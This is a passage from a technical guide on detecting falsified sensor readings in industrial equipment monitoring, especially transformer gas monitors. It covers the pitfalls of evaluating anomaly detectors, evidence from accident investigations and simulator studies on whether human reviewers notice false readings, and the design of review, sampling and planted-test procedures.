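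A detector that flags moments at random can get a high F1 this way. Suppose it flags 1% of all moments and each attack lasts 600 readings. The chance that it flags at least one reading in an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%, so nearly every attack counts as fully detected. On a recording with SWaT's share of attack data, the credited moments make up 12.1% of the total and the false alarms 0.9%. Precision, the share of moments counted as flagged that are real attacks, is then 93%. With recall at 99.8%, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.96.

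The rule is even less suitable for condition monitoring. At one gas reading every four hours, 600 readings take 100 days, and a detector that flagged only the last one would get full credit for a warning more than three months late. The delay before the first alarm is a more useful figure.

Researchers have since proposed other measures, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 of them with detectors that guess. In a single run, guessing scored competitively on at most about a tenth of the 250 main test recordings under any of the measures. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, guessing scored nearly as well as the best real detector on 60% of the recordings by AUC, but on about 8% by measures based on precision and recall. An owner should therefore ask how many runs a published figure was chosen from, and prefer measures based on precision and recall.

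Another safeguard is to correct scores for what random guessing would achieve. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the formula (score − random score) / (maximum − random score). On SWaT, with a random score of 0.969, a point-adjusted F1 of 0.98 becomes 0.011/0.031, or 0.35.

### Turbines and protection relays

GE has done some of the most extensive work on detecting false readings in power equipment, under the name Digital Ghost. In *Cyberattack Detection for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2018), Yan, Mestha and colleagues at GE's research centre trained a classifier on simulated gas turbine data from 751 normal runs and 936 attack runs. The classifier used 132 summary figures calculated from 24 measurements. It caught 99.04% of attacks with 1% false alarms when tested on held-back parts of the same simulated data, which covered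 11 kinds of attack.

In a later GE project for gas compression stations, detection rates depended on the choice of test data. Nielsen (2020), in *Cyber-Physical Protection for Natural Gas Compression*, reports 98.05% detection with 1% false alarms when the test data came from the same simulations as the training data. On separate simulation runs, detection was 92.80% with 0.63% false alarms. The share of missed attacks rose from about 2% to 7%, although a slightly stricter alarm threshold may explain part of the rise. Nielsen expected detection to be harder at a real station because of how the turbine behaves during load changes, and also listed operators' distrust of AI as an obstacle.

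GE has also tested Digital Ghost on a real machine. GE Research reports that it detected, identified and countered small simulated attacks on a working gas turbine at the company's test stand in Greenville, South Carolina. GE describes the tests as sensor spoofing at full speed and full load. They are much better evidence than a simulation that the method can work on real equipment. However, the 99% accuracy that GE Research quotes in the same statement comes from the earlier simulation and laboratory tests, and the stand has more than 4,000 instruments, far more than most owners have on any machine.

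Protection relays are another popular subject. A transformer's differential relay compares the current going in with the current coming out and disconnects the unit if they do not match. Jahromi and colleagues simulated two cases in which falsified currents made the relay disconnect a healthy transformer. The intruder had either tampered with a component before it reached the substation or gained remote access with stolen credentials. Their autoencoder caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Each test had 100 attacks, so the result is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The researchers call for tests on a wider range of scenarios.

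*A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays* (Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy in detecting cyberattacks on relays that protect power lines, and 99.37% with noisy measurements. The method uses only measurements made at the relay's own end of the line, which are harder for an intruder to change than those that arrive over a network.

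These results don't transfer to gas monitors. Jahromi and colleagues had 4,800 current samples a second for each phase and 384,000 training examples from a simulator. A monitor that reports five gases every four hours takes only 2,190 readings a year, and would need almost ten days to collect the 288 values that the autoencoder judges at once. A supplier who cites relay or turbine results for a transformer health product should have separate results for data sampled this slowly.

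### One real alarm in 1,900

Most warnings in the earlier wind-turbine example were false because faults were rare, and falsified readings are probably much rarer. Suppose a utility checks 500 transformers once a day with a detector that catches 95% of falsifications and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks where the data is genuine, and that one transformer's data is falsified once in a year.

- Checks in a year: 500 × 365 = 182,500
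- False alarms: 1% of 182,500 = 1,825
- Real alarms: 95% of 1 = 0.95

About one alarm in 1,900 would be real, and staff would have to deal with five false alarms every day. On the SWaT test bed, where 12.1% of the data comes from attacks, 93% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, because attacks are more than 20,000 times as common there as in the utility's checks.

If a technician took an oil sample after each alarm, the utility would collect 1,825 samples a year, an average of 3.65 per transformer. With 2,000 samples, it could test every transformer each quarter without a detector. The detector's advantage would be speed, since an alarm could prompt a sample within days of the change.

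A second check before anyone acts, if it is independent of the first, greatly improves the odds that a confirmed alarm is real. Suppose the utility also compares the readings with a physical estimate, and this confirms 90% of real falsifications and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms.

| Arrangement | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.95 | 1,825 | 1 in 1,900 |
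| Detector and an independent check | 0.86 | 18 | 1 in 22 |
| Detector and a check that repeats a fifth of its errors | 0.86 | 365 | 1 in 430 |

The drawback is that the chance of catching the falsification falls from 95% to 86%. The last row shows what happens when both checks tend to fail together, for example because a heatwave causes errors in both the detector and the physical estimate. The owner can measure this tendency by counting how often the second check agrees with alarms that turned out to be false. Two detectors trained on the same data are likely to share many errors, so buying a second one may help very little.

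If the utility improved only the detector, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 5 in a million for half the alarms to be real. To show that a detector achieves this, the utility would need roughly 576,000 normal checks without a false alarm, which is more than three years of data from the whole fleet.

The count overstates the number of wasted alarms because it includes every alarm not caused by falsified data. Some of these alarms will come from drifting sensors or developing faults, which the owner also wants to find. That is a good reason to install a detector mainly for maintenance and to treat the detection of falsified data as an extra benefit.

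### Questions for a supplier

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* blames flawed evaluation for the fact that it is still unclear which detection methods perform best. A buyer cannot settle that, but can ask for information that makes a supplier's claim checkable:

1. Did the data come from a simulator, a test bed or working equipment, and how often did that equipment report readings?
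2. Did the detector train on attacks? If so, how well did it detect a type of attack that the supplier had left out of training?
3. How many false alarms would it raise per week on our fleet, and what did it raise at an existing customer's site in the first year?
4. Did the supplier use point adjustment or choose the best of several runs, and what would a random detector have scored on the same test?
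5. How small a change in each reading can it detect, in ppm or degrees, and how long does this take?
6. When does it update its idea of normal, and what prevents a long falsification from becoming part of it?
7. Who checked the training data? Studies have found that detectors can be evaded, and Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, add that good results on clean data do not predict how well a detector copes with contaminated training data.

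A supplier whose customers already use the detector should be able to answer the third question from its records. If the supplier gives only a percentage, the owner can multiply it by the number of checks a year, as in the example above.

### A trial on the owner's own equipment

Before relying on a detector, the owner should run it for several months without acting on its alarms. The supplier trains it on past data, sets the threshold and changes nothing during the trial. The trial should include a change of season and, if possible, an outage or a change in how the plant runs, because the threshold is most likely to fail at these times. With 500 transformers, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 450 alarms in three months. If the trial produces 2,000 alarms, normal behaviour has probably shifted, and the supplier needs to explain how the product will deal with that.

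The trial shows how many false alarms to expect but gives almost no information about detection, since it will probably contain no falsified data. To test detection, the owner's staff can alter some readings in a copy of the archive without telling the supplier which ones. Most of the altered values should stay within the machine's normal range, because those were the ones the pipeline classifiers missed. Staff then record which changes the detector flagged, how large each change was and how many days passed before the first alarm. If the detector finds 19 of 20 changes, its true detection rate could still be as low as 75%, so a trial of this size can expose a poor detector but cannot prove a claim of 95%.

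The owner should also run the same altered archive through the simpler checks they already have, such as a CUSUM or comparing oil temperature with load. Kim and colleagues used untrained networks as a baseline for a similar reason. If the simpler checks find nearly as many of the changes, the owner can save the money or spend it on more laboratory samples. The owner should keep the altered archive where the supplier cannot train on it, and repeat the test after every update.

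## Whether human reviewers notice plausible false readings

Detectors pass their alarms to a person, and an engineer usually makes the final health assessment. Owners often count that engineer as a safeguard against false data, but the evidence for doing so is indirect. Faulty instruments have misled operators in several well-investigated accidents, and a few small experiments have tested operators or pilots with manipulated displays. Many studies have also examined how people check a computer's advice. None of this work tested maintenance engineers judging a machine's health from weeks of plausible but falsified trends.

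### A falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot distillation tower and overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the actual liquid level in the tower and compares it with the level shown on the operators' screen.

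The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and was miscalibrated. As the liquid rose far above that span, the displayed level slowly fell.

| Time | Displayed level (feet) | True level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 13:04 | 7.9 | 158 |

The tower overflowed at 13:14, and the vapour exploded six minutes later. The operator at the control board had watched the level reading fall for more than three hours and believed it, because the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. A random error might have looked odd, but this one matched what an experienced person expected.

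Several other signs pointed to the true level, and the crew had a reason to discount each of them:

- **The first high-level alarm** sounded at 3:09 in the morning and stayed on throughout. Crews routinely filled the tower past that point during a start-up, so it told them nothing new.
- **The second high-level alarm** was separate from the transmitter and had failed. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.
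- **The sight glass**, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. The operator knew this and did not ask anyone to look.
- **The tower's pressure** jumped at 12:41. The crew put this down to overheating, which was common in earlier start-ups, and opened a valve to relieve it.

The flow readings were the best evidence that the tower's level reading was wrong. At 10:10 the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Almost nothing was actually leaving, but even the displayed figures meant that the unit was gaining (20,000 − 4,100)/24, or about 660 barrels an hour, while the tower's level appeared to fall. The two flows were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance. The operator also thought liquid was moving from the tower into other equipment, because the night shift's log entry did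 not make clear that this equipment was already full.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night, and tired people tend to fix on one explanation. Other staff had reported before the start-up that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair, and the people who ran the start-up did not know the reading was wrong.

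### Taum Sauk and Three Mile Island

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir at night and generated electricity by releasing it. On 14 December 2005 the reservoir overflowed and collapsed, and the flood washed out a state park. Water was running over the top, but the dispatcher, who ran the plant remotely, testified that the computer readings had shown nothing unusual about the water level, according to Lieb in *Ameren employee nothing unusual before reservoir collapsed*.

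The Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* describes an email of 7 October 2005 in which the superintendent of Ameren's plant warned at least ten colleagues that broken water gauges could cause an overflow. Managers thought temporary fixes were enough. One was to keep the water two feet lower, which reduced the plant's output. The newspaper's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* says the superintendent told investigators of pressure from people "above him and below him" who wanted to know why. Nobody was on site at night to look at the water.

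Warning probes should have caught the overflow whatever the gauges showed. The Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure* summarises the state utility regulator's finding that staff had moved the probes so high that the water never touched them. An Ameren engineer thought staff had probably raised them because waves kept setting off false alarms. Das and Grisaru described the same habit in transformer control rooms.

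Taum Sauk is the accident closest to condition monitoring. The Texas City crew had contrary evidence available nearby, but the Taum Sauk dispatcher was far from the reservoir, with a normal reading, probes that had raised no alarm and no colleague on site. More experience or closer attention to the screen would hardly have helped the dispatcher.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve moved. The Kemeny Commission found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. The commission also noted that their employer had installed the light in response to the same kind of valve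 failure at the plant a year earlier.

The operators also misinterpreted a measurement that was probably right. The indicated water level was rising, so they feared the system was filling completely and cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. According to Physics Today, they should have realized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that the reactor was losing water. But more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind.

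A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Staff also misjudged the water level at first, but isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which made the mistake less dangerous. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the Three Mile Island operators could have kept the accident small, but it pointed to deficient training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

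Accident investigations are strong evidence about why people discount true information, but they cannot show how often this happens, because an operator who distrusts a bad gauge and has it replaced rarely appears in an official report. The crews also had little time, whereas an engineer reviewing a slow gas trend may have days.

A more important difference is that nobody at these plants was trying to hide anything. At Texas City, the pressure and flow readings could contradict the level reading because no one had altered them to match. An intruder may falsify related readings too, as Stuxnet did. A careful falsification would therefore probably be harder to notice than the false readings in these accidents.

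### Pilots and operators in simulators

Experiments can show how many people notice false readings, which accident reports cannot. The largest sample is from *Safety vs. Security* (2019), in which 30 airline pilots flew simulated approaches with false vertical guidance. Following it would have landed the aircraft too far along the runway.

Twenty-six of the 30 pilots broke off the approach, on average at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. The other four landed because they had a good view of the runway. This result is encouraging, but several conditions favoured the pilots. They knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, though not when or how one would occur. The simulated weather was good, and lights beside the runway gave them an independent check on their height. Some said that the deception would be harder to spot in poor visibility or during an automatic landing. However,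 the pilots flew without a full crew, which may have made the task harder than in service.

Other flights in the same experiment tested false alarms. A false ground-proximity warning led 20 of the 30 pilots to abandon their first approach. When it sounded again on the second approach, 11 of those 20 switched the warning system off. After repeated false warnings of nearby aircraft, 26 pilots set the collision-warning system to a less demanding mode or switched it off. Those who chose the less demanding mode did so after an average of 4.5 false instructions. Most of these decisions were sensible at the time, but they left the aircraft less protected against a real hazard, just as the raised probes left the reservoir at Taum Sauk.

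Experiments in nuclear control rooms are closer to industrial monitoring but much smaller. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) reports a test of one crew of two licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. In four runs, the instruments showed normal values during a serious leak. Two of these runs reproduced a relief valve stuck open, as happened at Three Mile Island.

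The reactor core stayed cool in every run. In a few cases the operators remarked that something was wrong with the indicators, and once they joked that it could be a cyber attack. They mostly followed their written procedures, and explained that they normally diagnose problems only once the plant is stable. Automatic safety systems also acted, so the outcome does not show that the crew recognized the readings as false.

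Adams and colleagues report no detection rate or detection time. They caution that a real crew would be larger, that some alarm panels were missing, and that the operators changed their strategy partway through. A single crew could not have produced a useful percentage anyway. Even if it had noticed all four falsifications, the true rate for such crews could still have been below 50%, since a crew that notices 48% of falsifications would notice all four about one time in 19.

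Researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) have run several related studies. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot in which a simulated attack raised the reactor's pressure while the pressure readings stayed frozen. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and so noticed that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. The operators brought the plant to a safe state with their existing procedures. Once they learned that an attack was possible, they began to doubt other information.

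A later study, *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), gave eight nuclear operators four scenarios each, with failures that could have been either technical faults or cyber attacks. The researchers warned the operators of a possible cyber incident before the last two runs. Three operators raised a cyber security concern, four times in all, and only after the warning. If the warning had made no difference, all four concerns would have fallen in the warned half of the runs by chance about one time in 20. Two of the four came from the same person, so this is only a hint that warnings help. The operators' ratings of their workload, confidence and understanding did not differ significantly with the warning.

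The same presentation covers a study of five air traffic controllers who watched for trouble on a radar display. They did not suspect a cyber attack when three aircraft showed clearly wrong altitudes. They suspected one only in the last scenario, where aircraft jumped backwards or appeared twice and a message from the intruders came up on the screen. The study was fairly artificial, since it used still pictures and had people playing the pilots (Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen, 2023, *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures*). In IFE's nuclear simulator studies, the security team's part followed a script.

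Nystad also interviewed 20 operators and managers from four nuclear crews in Sweden and the United States. They said they would investigate any abnormal indication but would first assume a technical failure. That assumption is reasonable because most odd readings come from faults. It did no harm in the simulators, where the same procedures covered both faults and attacks.

The assumption is riskier in condition monitoring. An engineer who decides that one temperature sensor has failed may keep trusting the other readings from the same cabinet. But if someone has altered data in that cabinet's gateway, those readings are no more trustworthy than the first. The engineer therefore needs to ask which other readings took the same route, even without knowing the cause.

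Research on power grids began earlier but has produced few measurements. US government researchers studying operator training found that grid simulators could mimic physical disruptions but not bad data from the computers themselves. *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs*, in Kentucky Living, describes how the researchers and a software company added false-data scenarios, which working operators from the Bonneville Power Administration tried out. The project shows that training had neglected the problem, but it does not show how well operators cope with it.

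Smidts, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats*, found little research on how nuclear operators respond to such threats. Excluding the first IFE pilot, the studies described here included ten identified nuclear operators in total. They can suggest what helps people notice false readings, but they cannot provide a detection rate that an owner could use in a risk assessment.

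### Checking a machine's advice

An engineer who reviews an AI assessment of equipment health sees a recommendation alongside the sensor readings, and the recommendation can affect how carefully the engineer checks those readings. Automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight, can lead a person to miss a problem that the computer did not flag or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

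In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. When the computer aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, most students followed it, even though the other gauges were correct and in view. Because the aid was usually right, the students had a reason to stop checking.

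Professionals are less prone to accepting wrong AI suggestions, but they still do it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

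In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, 44 physicians in Pakistan with general training in AI used a chatbot to help diagnose written cases. Despite this training, those given advice with deliberate errors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those given correct advice.

Checking is even harder when the thing being looked for is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener would. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

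Far fewer than 1% of readings are falsified. In the earlier example of 500 transformers, staff faced about five alarms a day and one falsification a year. An engineer could clear more than a thousand alarms before meeting a falsified reading, and would have learned by then that clearing them is nearly always right. The effect probably runs in the same direction as in the image searches, but the figures do not carry over directly because an engineer has longer to decide and can order a test.

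Explanations are often proposed as a way to make reviewers more careful, but the results are mixed. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to check. Explanations seem to help only when they make the advice easier to check, not just more persuasive.

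Neither result shows whether reviewers would notice falsified inputs, because those explanations concerned the model's reasoning. Suppose an AI system rates a transformer healthy and explains that acetylene has stayed at 1 ppm for six months. If someone has falsified the acetylene values, the explanation accurately describes false data, and an engineer can check every step without finding a mistake. The explanation is useful only if it leads the engineer to compare the 1 ppm with a laboratory result.

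### Radiologists and altered scans

A distant comparison comes from a medical study in which reviewers had only the altered records. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the changes diagnosed cancer in about 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in about 95% of the scans with tumours removed.

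After the researchers told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them a new set of images, the radiologists still took more than half of the added tumours for real and missed roughly nine in ten of the removed ones. The warning helped them somewhat with added tumours but very little with removed ones. The tampering also fooled a cancer-screening AI, so a hospital that used it as a second opinion would have received the same wrong reading twice.

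Three radiologists are a very small sample, and a CT scan differs greatly from a gas trend. A scan contains millions of values that might retain traces of editing, while a DGA record gives a reviewer only a handful of numbers to examine. But false gas values have to stay plausible for months as load and weather change, and when compared with every laboratory sample, whereas the radiologists in the experiment had no second scan for comparison.

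Some defences do not depend on radiologists spotting altered scans. Researchers have since trained programs to detect them, and Mirsky and colleagues recommended that hospitals sign scans digitally.

### What decides whether experience helps

Supporters of human review have a good case, because an experienced engineer knows things that a model may have no record of, such as that a certain pump runs hot after a filter change or that a certain transformer gains a little hydrogen every summer. The operator in the IFE pilot noticed frozen readings without any security tool, from a sense of how the reactor behaves. Engineers can also check the machine in person or ask someone who is there.

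The case for doubting that reviewers notice plausible false readings is equally strong, and part of it is logical. An engineer's approval is evidence against falsification only if the engineer is less likely to approve false data than true data. Suppose one transformer in 1,000 has falsified gas readings, and an engineer accepts 98% of genuine records from healthy units. If the false readings are copied from an earlier healthy period and the engineer has nothing else to check, the engineer will accept about 98% of those too. The chance that approved readings are false is therefore still about 1 in 1,000.

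Now suppose the same engineer sees a recent laboratory result beside the trend and therefore rejects 60% of the falsified records. If the engineer accepts 98% of the genuine records, an approval lowers the chance that a record is falsified to about 1 in 2,450.

Reviewers first need independent evidence to notice a false reading, but the accidents show that this is not enough. The evidence also has to be presented to them in a way that makes the conflict visible. At Texas City, the flows were shown on two screens, and the operator would have had to combine them while running three process units. An engineer who has to open a separate archive to find a laboratory report is in a similar position, though with less urgency.

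The reviewer must also have no easy way to explain away the conflict. A gas monitor known for reading low is a poor safeguard, because staff will blame any disagreement on the monitor. The ratio check against laboratory samples replaces that reputation with a measured range. Known defects in the checks themselves, such as a dirty sight glass or a probe that someone has moved, need particular attention, because a check that cannot respond to a fault gives the same result as a working check when there is no fault.

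Experience helps most when a machine responds quickly and a person can sense the response. A pump operator who changes the flow expects the motor current to move within seconds, so a frozen reading will look wrong. Dissolved gases in a transformer change over weeks, and nobody can sense whether 40 ppm of ethylene is right for a particular day. Someone who knows the transformer's history can notice a sudden jump or an implausibly flat line, but is unlikely to notice a slow false trend that stays within the unit's normal range.

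Suspicion can also make people distrust sound readings. After the false landing guidance, 25 of the 26 pilots who broke off their approach would not have trusted that guidance on a second attempt, and the IFE operators began to doubt readings that may have been sound. A pilot can switch to another landing aid, but an engineer who distrusts a gas monitor and has no other measurement can only wait for laboratory results while a transformer that may be failing stays in service.

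## Designing the human review and acting on doubtful readings

An engineer who doubts a gas monitor may have little time to work out whom to ask or what to measure. The owner can settle most of this in advance by deciding which health assessments a person reviews, what evidence that person sees and when somebody must take an independent measurement.

### Which assessments go to a person

A person cannot usefully review everything. At ten minutes each, the daily assessments of 500 transformers would take 83 hours, and staff with that instruction would soon approve whole lists at a time. A workable rule sends three groups to an engineer:

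- assessments that would lead to a costly step, such as an outage, a replacement or the postponement of planned maintenance
- changes from "investigate" to "healthy" with no repair on file
- a random selection of units that the model rates healthy

Owners are most likely to leave the randomly selected units out of the review, although only this group can reveal a false all-clear on a unit whose rating never changed. Two of these random reviews each working day cover about 500 units a year. Together with the five daily alarms in the earlier example, they take a little over an hour a day.

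Healthy ratings also deserve attention because models confuse early faults with normal ageing. Udeh, Pirker and Prossegger (2026), in *Characterizing the Moderate-Class Diagnostic Bottleneck in ML-Based Transformer Defect Diagnosis*, tested nine types of model on 1,097 records that experts had labelled normal, moderate or faulty. The best model rated 83.3% of the moderate cases as normal. But the average score they report for that class implies that the model missed at most half of them, so the 83.3% may come from a single split of the data. The records contain 944 normal units and 136 moderate ones, so even if the model missed only half of the moderate units, about one in 15 of its "normal" ratings would be wrong.

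The models were less certain about moderate cases than about normal ones, so an owner can also have a person review the least certain healthy ratings. This would not catch readings copied from a healthy period, because the models would be confident about those.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The reviewer should examine the evidence and record a provisional opinion before seeing the model's verdict. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants liked those designs less, so an owner should expect complaints about the extra time.

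One screen should show the reviewer the latest independent measurement with its date, its ratio to the online reading and the usual range of that ratio. It should also show the age of the last genuine reading, the gap between the measured oil temperature and the temperature expected from the load, and the other readings that came through the same gateway. The reviewer also needs to know what has changed recently, including the model. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the configuration baseline that North American utilities keep under the grid standard CIP-010. The screen should therefore show the model's version, and staff should rerun the reference set after every update.

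### Compulsory measurements and the right to overrule

| Situation | Independent measurement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates the unit healthy, reviewer has doubts | Reviewer can order one | Any reviewer, alone |
| Model says "investigate", reviewer thinks the unit is healthy | Compulsory before closing the case | Reviewer and a second engineer |
| Readings suggest an outage or a replacement | Compulsory, unless waiting is dangerous | Asset manager with grid operations |
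| Somebody changed a monitor, gateway or controller without a work order | Compulsory for every machine on that route | Head of maintenance |
| Last measurement is older than a fault would need to become dangerous | Compulsory before the next "healthy" rating | Reviewer |
| Immediate danger to people | None, act first | Whoever is on duty |

The rules make it easier for a reviewer to raise the model's assessment of risk than to lower it, because a mistaken "healthy" prompts no further check. This bias would be expensive if it led to outages, but in most of these cases it only requires taking a sample. The second engineer should look at the evidence before hearing the first one's opinion. A manager who is responsible for output should not be able to close a case alone, given the pressure that the Taum Sauk superintendent described.

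For each review, the system should keep the exact input the model received, the model version, the provisional opinion, the final decision, the measurement that supported it and the reason for any disagreement. After a year, the owner can compare the disagreements with later samples. If engineers dismissed 40 "investigate" ratings and later samples confirmed that 39 of those units were healthy, the model's threshold is probably too low. If ten of the 40 had faults, the engineers are dismissing ratings too easily.

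### When an oil sample pays for itself

Suppose an oil test costs $1,000, including the technician's visit, and would avert a $5 million loss if the transformer has a hidden fault. The test is worth its cost if the chance of such a fault exceeds 1,000/5,000,000, or one in 5,000. Udeh and colleagues put the cost of replacing a failed transformer at several million dollars, so a $5 million loss is realistic for a large unit.

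The calculation assumes that the sample always finds the fault and that the owner can then prevent the whole loss. If the sample finds it 80% of the time and the owner can prevent half the loss, the expected saving is $2 million and the threshold rises to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An engineer with a specific reason for doubt would rarely put the chance of a fault that low.

A check against a physical estimate should come before sampling in response to a detector alarm. In the earlier example of 500 transformers, this check reduced a year's 1,826 detector alarms to 19. Sampling those 19 costs $19,000. Sampling the other 1,807 would cost $1.8 million and find, on average, 0.095 falsifications a year. Finding them would be worth at most $475,000 a year, even if each hid a $5 million fault. This calculation leaves out ordinary faults, which an engineer would judge from the gas trend.

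### Taking the unit out of service

An outage costs far more than a sample, and the owner pays for it even if the alarm is false. Suppose a week's inspection costs $140,000, and there is a 2% chance that another component fails while the unit is out and customers lose power, at a cost of $3 million. The expected cost of the outage is $140,000 + 0.02 × $3,000,000, or $200,000. The outage is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault exceeds 200,000/5,000,000, or 4%, which is 200 times the threshold for a sample.

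Most doubtful readings fall between the two thresholds. If an engineer puts the chance of a fault at 1%, leaving the transformer alone has an expected cost of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for an outage. If a sample detects 90% of such faults and gives a false alarm on 2% of healthy units, a bad result raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 31%, which justifies the outage, and a clean one lowers it to 0.1%. Acting on the result reduces the expected cost to about $12,000, including the sample. Since 0.1% is still above the 0.02% threshold, a second sample some weeks later is also worth its price.

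The threshold for an outage also depends on what else is out of service. If a neighbouring transformer is already down and the chance of a power cut is 20%, the expected cost of the outage rises to $740,000 and the threshold to about 15%. Grid operations should therefore share the decision, particularly when several units raise alarms at once through one gateway, because an intruder may be sending false warnings to get the owner to act on them.

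If a machine's failure could injure someone, its owner should set shutdown limits that no cost estimate can override. The $1,000 figure leaves out the risk to the technician, which is a reason to sample remotely or with the power off if the suspected fault is severe. Reducing the load is often sensible while engineers wait for the laboratory results.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airport screeners almost never see the weapons they look for. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software reveals the test and removes the image so that the screener can judge the real bag.

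An owner can test engineers by mixing altered copies of past records with the genuine cases on the review screen. This may also improve their performance. Wolfe and colleagues had shown in an earlier experiment that people miss rare targets, and in 2007 they reported that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

If the reviewers catch all 30 of 30 planted cases, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 9.5% of such cases. Reviewers with a 9.5% miss rate would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. After a perfect score, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a miss rate below 5% takes about 60 cases and below 1% about 300. One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

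These figures describe the team as a whole. If five reviewers each saw six of the 30 cases, a reviewer who caught all six could still be missing up to 39% of falsified records. Few utilities will have enough cases to rate individuals, and trying to do so would be unwise because engineers who fear a bad score will order a sample for everything. Reviewers who doubt every record will also catch all 30 cases, so the owner should count how many genuine records they doubted in the same period.

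Some planted cases should contain a conflict that the reviewer can find, such as a laboratory result that no longer fits the online trend. Others should be consistent throughout, with an out-of-date laboratory sample as the only weakness. The right response to those is to order a new measurement, and that request should count as a catch.

### Keeping planted cases out of operations

A planted case is a false reading that the owner creates as a test, and it must never reach anyone who would act on it. The altered copy should exist only in the review software, on a server that cannot write to the monitor, the SCADA system, the database or the training data. The software should tell the reviewer that the case was a test as soon as they submit a decision, before any work order, load change or sampling request goes out. The reviewer then judges the genuine record.

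The real machine still needs monitoring during a test. Its alarms should go to the control room by the usual route, and a real alarm should cancel the test immediately. One engineer outside the test should hold the list of planted cases and have the authority to stop the programme. That engineer should suspend it during storms, outages and suspected intrusions. Reviewers sometimes telephone the control room instead of filling in a form, so operators need a quick way to ask the engineer whether a case is planted. If they get no answer, they should treat the case as real.

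Each case should have an identifier and an expiry date. Staff can hash the older database records before and after each round and compare the hashes to confirm that nothing leaked into the archive.

The programme could also teach people to dismiss a genuine falsification as another test. Reviewers therefore need a firm rule to treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test. It does so as soon as they submit a decision, so they gain nothing by guessing.

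### What to do when readings are in doubt

The first hour of the response should use few resources, because the cause may only be faulty equipment. The order of the steps matters because repairing the equipment too soon can destroy evidence, while investigating too slowly can leave a machine running on false data.

1. Make the machine safe. Send someone to read the gauge on the tank, and run the cooling fans or the pump by hand if automatic controls depend on the doubtful reading. Leave the protection relays in service, and reduce the load if nobody can confirm the temperature.
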